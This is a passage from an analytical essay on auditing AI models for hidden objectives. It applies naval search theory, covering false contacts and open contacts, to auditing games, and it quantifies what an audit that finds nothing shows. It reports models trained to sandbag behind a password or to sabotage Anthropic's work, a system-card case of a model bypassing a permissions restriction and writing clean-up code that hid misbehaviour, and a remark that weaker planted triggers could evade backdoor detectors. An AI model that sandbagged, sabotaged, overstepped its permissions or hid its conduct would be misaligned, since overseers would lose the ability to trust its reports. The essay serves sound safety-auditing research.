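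Skill also matters for false contacts. A skilled auditor who got a confession under steering could apply the same steering to an unmodified Llama and see whether it also confessed. That would shorten the investigation (τ) without changing how often false confessions occur (ν). The two explanations are therefore compatible, and the harm a bad tool does depends on the auditor's skill.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the rival explanation with a stronger auditor. They collected odd behaviours from models with nothing planted, edited the prompts, and measured whether each edit changed the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted the effect of an edit. Some agents could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions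 about activations), and a natural-language autoencoder (trained to describe an activation in English in enough detail for a second model to rebuild it).

All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none of them beat reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor. Manual and automated attempts to get the agents to use the tools better did not change it, which makes poor use a less likely explanation, though five consultations is a small number. In some cases a tool pointed to the right cause, and in others it missed the cause or misled the agent. Predicting the effect of an edit is also a different task from searching for an unknown objective. The accompanying paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), notes that results from planted behaviours vary with how researchers trained the model and may not transfer to behaviours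 that arose naturally.

A third possibility is that the tool loses the relevant information before the auditor sees it, in which case more skill would not help. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but monitors that read the English description of the activation recovered little of it.

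Denamganaï scored each monitor against one that received shuffled evidence. Auditing games could use a similar control by giving one group of auditors no tool, a second group the tool's real output, and a third group output from an unrelated model. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much distraction hurts auditors' performance, and comparing it with the second would show how much the real information helps. Comparing only the first two groups would give the sum of these effects.

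Better tools may reduce the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made changes that reduced false claims in the descriptions and improved results on auditing tasks. They also found that results on every test improved early in an autoencoder's training, but long training could make some auditing results worse, so an auditor may do better with an earlier version.

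In most of these experiments, using a tool takes only the auditor's attention, but in the game described in *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent gives up two turns each time it asks for interpretability output. When the agent could only question the model, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning. If a model never mentions its objective, even a tool that produces many false contacts might be worth the two turns.

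### Control models and false accusations

All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour. If auditors had been asked whether a model had one, always answering yes would have earned a perfect score. To learn how often auditors wrongly conclude that a model has such a behaviour, the organisers need *control models*, in which they have planted nothing of the kind the auditors are looking for.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) deliberately made their controls confusing. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared two models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and three controls that did not sandbag. It also gave some of the models odd habits that would attract suspicion. One control, Baobab, overused double negatives, and another, Maple, sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while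 reasoning.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three control models, none of which was sandbagging. They gave only 25 per cent to Cedar, which was sandbagging on most of the tests, and recommended it as the only model fit for release. They were right about one of the five models. Their probabilities may be exaggerated, because to win they had to give a real sandbagger at least 90 per cent.

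The third control, Yew, was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original Llama model as a trusted reference, but they expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab as suspicious partly because it had answered 49.9 per cent of questions correctly, which seemed too close to half to be an accident.

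The probes responded strongly to Cedar on many tests, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, so the team did not trust them enough to rely on the Cedar result. False contacts can therefore waste an auditor's time and also lead the auditor to discount a real contact from the same instrument. Another false contact was simple to correct. Maple's probe scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

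In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training on one correct answer raised Cedar's scores so much that the team recognised it as a sandbagger, and they also cleared Maple. They still accused Baobab and Yew, and they no longer accused Oak, the other sandbagger, which they had identified correctly before. They ran out of time before they could train Yew, or train Oak on the one task where it sandbagged. Later analysis suggests that these experiments would probably have corrected the mistakes about Yew and Oak. The time limits cover whole phases, so they don't show how much of the 240 hours went on each wrong lead.

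The team did not use sparse autoencoders during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards and found features about hedging and errors in both sandbagging models. But in the unmodified Llama model, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

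Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a better result with easier targets in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and added two controls. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations, and one researcher had two hours to judge the five models. The researcher classified all five correctly, with confidence that a model was a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each control.

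One control, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report. The researcher looked for other clear cases of sabotage by the controls but could not confirm any. This is a rare published example of an auditor following up a false contact and setting it aside, although in a real audit Anthropic would have investigated further.

The researcher had two hours for 2,100 conversations, less than four seconds each, so they read those with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The automated summary alone exposed only one saboteur. Scores for single conversations almost always detected the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it because the controls also misbehaved erratically.

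Both controls misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who compared the models only with the released version would probably have suspected all five. A control therefore needs training similar to the suspect model's, apart from the planted behaviour.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports many more verdicts on controls. Its auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read up to 50 answers from a model and either described a hidden behaviour or concluded there was none. The controls were the unmodified Llama and a copy of it trained on a harmless model's answers. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor nearly always found one, usually a vague aim of keeping users engaged.

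| Audit | Control models | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, practice game without odd habits | 3 | 0 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 3 | 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same 3 | 2 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 2 | 0 |
| *Distillation for Incrimination*, denial forbidden | Unmodified Llama | 92% of verdicts |
| | Copy of a harmless model | 82% of verdicts |
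| *Distillation for Incrimination*, two other prompts | Unmodified Llama | 51% and 47% of verdicts |

The games with people have too few controls to establish a rate. At 95 per cent confidence, three accusations out of three imply only that the true rate is above 37 per cent, and none out of two implies only that it is below 78 per cent, so a rate of 50 per cent would be compatible with both. The difference between the two games probably reflects the odd habits and the hidden sandbagging in the first, but this can't be confirmed from these numbers alone.

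An accusation is weak evidence when the auditor often accuses clean models. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the automated auditor accuses every model that does. If it also accuses 92 per cent of clean models, an accusation raises the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10 to 11 per cent. If it accuses 47 per cent of them, the probability rises to 19 per cent. The content of the accusation can be more informative than the verdict. If the auditor gives the same vague answer for an unmodified model, investigators can mark that answer as a known false contact and give more attention to a more specific one.

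### Accidental triggers in ordinary models

Researchers who look for backdoors have tested far more clean models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which several teams built detectors and tested them on models with and without planted triggers. Of the 1,730 clean models in 12 rounds of testing, 126 (7.3 per cent) were each misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The share ranged from 1 to 14 per cent across rounds.

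The programme's researchers suspected that these models contained accidental triggers, which are shortcuts that a model learns without anyone intending it to. For example, if most of the schools in its training images have a football pitch and few military bases do, a model may mistake a base with a pitch for a school. Anyone who discovered this could exploit it much as they would a planted trigger.

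The researchers compared the misjudged models with the other clean ones. In some rounds, the misjudged models were more likely to have had strong training against small malicious changes to their input. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible collections. But the detectors correctly cleared many other models with the same history, and the comparison didn't show that the misjudged models had accidental triggers. Some of the shared errors could also be due to chance, since few teams took part in some rounds.

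A second experiment searched for the triggers directly, in models that classify traffic signs. The researchers designed small patches to make a model misread a sign, similar in size and position to the planted triggers. The search found patches that worked on clean models, and in some of the models with planted triggers it rediscovered the planted effect. The other patches worked about equally well on both kinds of model, but none succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

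A trigger's reliability can help an investigator tell whether it was planted or accidental, but only because the organisers required planted triggers to be reliable. In one round with language models, the four best detectors separated clean from altered models perfectly. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference to detection. An attacker who accepted a lower success rate might make a planted trigger look accidental, and this could also defeat some detectors.

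Whether an accidental trigger is a false target depends on the purpose of the search. It is a false target for an investigator who wants to know if somebody tampered with the model, but a user who relies on the model still needs to know about it. The same is true of the flaws that Llama already had before AuditBench. An auditor who dismisses a contact should therefore report whether it was "not planted" or "harmless", since the two conclusions need different evidence.

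### Internal findings in system cards

Companies publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its testing. Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic often uses activation-reading tools for these cards. In one of their examples, a model had got round a restriction on its permissions, and the evaluators concluded from the tools' output that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". In another, the evaluators concluded that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour.

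The first claim explains away a suspicious action. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the restriction if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. That is a prediction about a situation the evaluators did not observe, and the tools did not help with such predictions in the experiment with edited prompts. An auditor who dismisses a contact because of this kind of explanation could be dismissing a real target.

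That result may not apply directly to the findings in system cards. Most behaviours in the experiment were simple, such as coding mistakes, while system cards often deal with more elaborate ones, such as writing code to deceive a grader, which a model may represent more clearly. Evaluators also tend to examine cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, and these may be more informative than the average case.

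It is safer to test the claim by changing the prompt or the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes, though a clean test is often hard to design. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend separating what required the tool from what a reader could learn from the transcript. Most case studies in system cards lack that comparison, so nobody can say how much the tool contributed.

The findings that evaluators dismissed would be as useful for planning a search as those they confirmed. If a card describes three findings from inside a model, the number of false contacts depends on whether the evaluators investigated five candidates or 500. If evaluators listed every candidate with its verdict and the hours spent on it, other auditors could estimate ν and τ.

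## What finding nothing shows when contacts were dismissed or left open

A list of candidates and verdicts would also help readers judge an audit that confirmed nothing. If the model has a hidden objective, the audit missed it in one of three ways: the instrument never responded to it, the instrument produced a contact that nobody investigated, or someone investigated the contact and wrongly dismissed it. The classical calculation covers only the first, because it assumes that every detection ends the search.

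The other two failures both occurred in the US Navy's searches for sunken submarines in the 1960s. Brundage (1988), in *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search Era*, describes how searchers looking for the *Scorpion* in 1968 photographed a bent piece of sheet metal. They couldn't tell whether it came from the submarine, so they left the contact open and searched elsewhere. Five months later they returned to the same area and within days found a large section of the hull.

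In June 1963, searchers looking for another submarine, the *Thresher*, photographed some nondescript debris. They learned only later that it was sticking out of the submarine's sail, the tower above the hull. On a later dive to the wreck, the crew of the deep-diving vessel *Trieste* reported seeing nothing, but the vessel was resting on a section of the *Thresher*, and their window was too high for them to see it.

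### The probability that an open contact is the target

Stone and Stanshine derived a formula for this probability, which McCray restates. It gives each contact a weight,

wᵢ = f(xᵢ)b(xᵢ) / (δ(xᵢ)B(xᵢ)).

Here f is the prior density of the target at the contact's location xᵢ, and b is the chance that broad search so far would have detected a target there. In the denominator, δ is the expected density of false targets and B is the chance of having detected one. The weight is therefore the density of real detections divided by the density of false ones. If P is the overall probability that broad search would have detected the target by now, contact i is the target with probability

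wᵢ / (1 − P + Σ wⱼ),

where the sum covers all the contacts and nobody has investigated any of them yet.

The formula compares explanations of the same set of contacts. If the target is not among them, all the contacts are false and the broad search missed the target, which happens with probability 1 − P. If contact i is the target, that contact is a real detection instead of a false one. When false targets follow a Poisson distribution, changing contact i from false to real replaces the factor δB with fb, which is why the weight is a ratio.

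A searcher can use this formula to calculate how much more likely an open contact is to be the target after searching elsewhere finds nothing. In an invented example, a search has a single contact, with a weight of 0.05, and P is also 0.05, so the contact has a 5 per cent chance of being the target. If further searching raises P to 0.8 without producing another contact, that chance rises to 0.05/0.25, or 20 per cent.

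The *Scorpion* team therefore had more and more reason to return to the bent metal. According to Brundage, the team could systematically measure how effective the search had been so far, but a major weakness of such methods was the value they assigned to clues. The metal was given too little value, and "five months were wasted". The prior was accurate, since the wreck lay within 260 yards of the cell with the highest prior probability (Richardson and Stone, 1971, *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*).

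Some contacts stay open after an inconclusive investigation. Each one's weight should be multiplied by the chance that a real target would still be unidentified, divided by the chance that a false target would be. If the investigation would have identified 60 per cent of real targets and 30 per cent of false ones by this point, the factor is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57.

McCray's equations for this case swap the two chances, judging by the thesis's own definitions. The thesis gives average identification times of 12 units for a real target and 16 for a false one. If these times are exponentially distributed, a contact still unidentified after 12 units should lose 22 per cent of its weight, but the printed equations would add 28 per cent.

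### A target that may not exist

McCray assumes the target is somewhere in the search region. An auditor can drop this assumption by making f sum to the probability that the target exists, instead of to 1. The formula keeps its form, but the term 1 − P then covers both the case where no target exists and the case where broad search missed it.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and broad search would detect it with probability 0.9. P is then 0.18. The auditor expects 20 false targets and would detect each with the same probability, so there should be about 18 false contacts. If there are exactly 18 contacts, all alike, each has a weight of 0.18/18, or 0.01.

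Investigators with a verification sensitivity v of 0.8 wrongly dismiss a real target 20 per cent of the time. If they always dismiss false contacts, a dismissal reduces a contact's weight from 0.01 to 0.002. The table shows the relative weight of each possibility when the investigators have confirmed nothing.

| | None investigated | Nine dismissed, v = 0.8 | All 18 dismissed, v = 0.8 | All 18 dismissed, v = 1 |
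|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden objective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Objective missed by the instrument | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Objective among the open contacts | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Objective wrongly dismissed | 0 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.928 | 0.856 | 0.82 |
| Probability that an objective exists | 20% | 14% | 6.5% | 2.4% |

The last row adds the three middle weights and divides by the total. The classical calculation would give 2.4 per cent in every column, because it counts only the case where the instrument missed the objective. An auditor who reported that figure without investigating any contacts would be claiming strong evidence from a search that had produced none.

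The probability stays at 20 per cent in the first column because 18 contacts is the number expected from false targets alone. Ten contacts would have lowered it to 13 per cent, and 30 would have raised it to 29 per cent. The auditor can use the count this way only if they know from other models how many false contacts to expect. An auditor who estimates that number from the same 18 contacts learns almost nothing from the count.

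The table also shows where more work would help. After nine dismissals, 70 per cent of the remaining probability of an objective lies in the nine open contacts. After 18, 64 per cent lies in the dismissed contacts. A perfect broad search could then reduce the probability of an objective only from 6.5 per cent to 4.8 per cent, because investigators would still dismiss a fifth of real targets. A second, independent investigation of the same 18 contacts would reduce it to 3.3 per cent.

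### Areas searched and contacts left open at sea

When the ATSB reviewed the search for MH370 in late 2016, Australian defence scientists updated the map of where the aircraft might be by removing the areas already searched. This treats the searched areas as certainly empty, although the review put the chance of detecting the debris field in the main search area at "more than 95 per cent". If the searched areas had originally held 80 per cent of the probability (an invented figure), a 5 per cent chance of missing the aircraft would mean they still held 17 per cent after the search.

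Removing them did little harm to planning, because that 17 per cent would be spread over almost 120,000 square kilometres, while the review identified an unsearched area of about 25,000 square kilometres as the most promising. The 17 per cent would matter more to someone asking how certain it was that the aircraft lay elsewhere.

The 579 contacts that the ATSB left uninspected add to that uncertainty. Suppose the aircraft is in the area searched and the sonar had a 5 per cent chance of missing it. The contacts would together add as much uncertainty as that 5 per cent if each had about one chance in 11,600 of being the aircraft. The true chance may well be lower, since the analysts had good reasons for their ranking, but readers can't compare "unlikely to be related to the aircraft" with that figure because it isn't a number.

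### What an audit report should state

AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026) reported that the latest search had ended in January without any findings. That alone could mean that the sonar produced no contacts, or that it produced hundreds and none proved to be the aircraft. The statement "The audit found no evidence of a hidden objective" is ambiguous in the same way.

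Geoscience Australia's 2022 review of old sonar data is more informative because readers can see how the contacts were judged. It found 11 contacts that the original search had not analysed. An outside expert in deep-water salvage agreed that none was likely to come from an aircraft debris field. Eight were probably geological. Three were possibly made by people, but each lay more than 20 nautical miles from the others, whereas a crash should leave many pieces close together. The experts relied on existing sonar images, without anyone inspecting the objects on site, and the agency said that verifying them would require more data.

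The review also reported that it covered only 4,900 of the 17,000 square kilometres requested. Data for the rest were missing, too coarse to show wreckage, or inaccessible to the agency. It sorted 73 square kilometres of gaps and poor coverage by cause, such as equipment failure and steep terrain.

An audit report could provide the same kinds of information.

| Item | Example from the MH370 searches | Equivalent in an audit |
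|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 29 per cent of the requested area, with gaps listed by cause | Layers and kinds of text covered, and those left out |
| Detection probability | Tests of each sonar system on planted targets | Share of planted objectives that produced a contact |
| Contacts raised | 661, in three classes | Number of contacts, the threshold, and how the auditor grouped near-copies |
| Contacts investigated | 82 | Number investigated, tests used and hours spent |
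| Grounds for dismissal | Photographs of rocks, or an object too isolated to be part of a debris field | For example, the feature was equally active before fine-tuning |
| Contacts left open | 579 | Number left open, and why the auditor stopped |

Audits also need to measure verification sensitivity, the probability that an investigator recognises a real target once it has been detected. The sonar tests are only a partial model for this because they tested detection alone. Before operations and after major maintenance, the ATSB required each sonar system to detect five purpose-built targets on the sea floor, in 650 metres of water.

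Auditors could measure v by mixing contacts caused by planted objectives with ordinary false contacts and giving them to investigators who don't know which are which. If the investigators recognised 16 out of 20 contacts caused by planted objectives, v would be about 0.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94. In the worked example with all 18 contacts dismissed, the probability of a hidden objective would then be between 3.6 and 11 per cent. Recognising 80 out of 100 would narrow this range to 5.1–8.3 per cent.

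The overall success rate in an auditing game can't be used in place of v, because a team can fail in two ways. It may never get a contact from the target, or it may get one and discount it, as happened in the sandbagging game.

### If the inputs are guesses

An auditor has to guess most of these numbers, so the result may be less precise than it looks. The next table shows how the probability changes when one input is varied at a time, starting from the case in which investigators with v = 0.8 have dismissed all 18 contacts and the probability is 6.5 per cent.

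| Input | Values tried | Probability that an objective exists |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability of broad search | 0.7 to 0.99 | 9.9% to 4.9% |
| Verification sensitivity | 0.5 to 0.95 | 12% to 3.5% |
| Share of contacts investigated | Half to all | 14% to 6.5% |
| False contacts expected | 9 to 36 | 10% to 4.5% |
| Prior probability of an objective | 5% to 50% | 1.5% to 22% |

The objection is partly right. If the detection probability and the verification sensitivity are both uncertain over these ranges, the answer could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14 per cent, so auditors should not report 6.5 per cent as if it were a measurement.

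But an auditor who leaves out the uncertain inputs and reports the classical 2.4 per cent is also guessing that the investigators looked at every contact and never made a mistake. Only one figure in the table is lower, and it requires a prior of 5 per cent. The table also shows that v is the input most worth measuring. A company that would release a model at 3 per cent but not at 12 should measure v before it relies on the audit.

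Disagreement about the prior matters less, because the auditor can report the strength of the evidence separately. Let d be the probability that broad search detects an objective if there is one, and s the share of the contacts' total weight that the investigators have examined. When the number of contacts is about what false targets alone would produce, confirming nothing multiplies the odds of an objective by

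1 − dsv.

In the example, this factor is 1 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.28 with all 18 contacts dismissed, 0.64 with half still open, and 1 with none investigated. Readers can apply the factor to their own prior.

### An objective that resembles the usual false contacts

These calculations use the same verification sensitivity for every possible objective, but some objectives will be harder to recognise. Suppose 12 of the 18 expected false contacts are features about fiction, and a hidden objective is equally likely to produce a contact that resembles the fiction group or the other six. Each fiction contact then has a weight of 0.0075, and each of the others 0.015.

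An auditor who prioritises contacts by weight will investigate the other six first. If those investigations are perfect and confirm nothing, the probability of an objective falls from 20 to 12 per cent. Each of the 12 remaining contacts looks unpromising, but together they still hold half of the original weight. If the auditor dismisses them as "more fiction features" without testing them and counts them as investigated, the calculation will wrongly give 2.4 per cent. The weights already reflect how common false contacts about fiction are, so dismissing a contact for that reason counts the same evidence twice. The contact should stay open until a test provides evidence beyond its resemblance to other fiction features.

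Testing may not be enough if the objective also looks harmless under investigation. Suppose four in five possible objectives are distinctive and the rest resemble fiction features, and investigators recognise 95 per cent of the first group but only 20 per cent of the second. The average v is still 0.8, and dismissing all 18 contacts gives the same 6.5 per cent. But the share of possible objectives that resemble fiction features rises from 20 per cent before the investigation to 59 per cent after it.

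A second round of investigation is then less useful than the average suggests. With the same success rates, it would reduce the probability to 5.1 per cent, not the 3.3 per cent calculated earlier. Even 5.1 per cent assumes that the second round is independent.

Auditors can miss this problem if they plant only distinctive objectives, because they will then measure v as 0.95 and report a probability of 3.5 per cent instead of 6.5. They should also plant objectives that resemble the false contacts they most often dismiss, such as an objective that appears mainly when the model writes fiction, and report v separately for each type.
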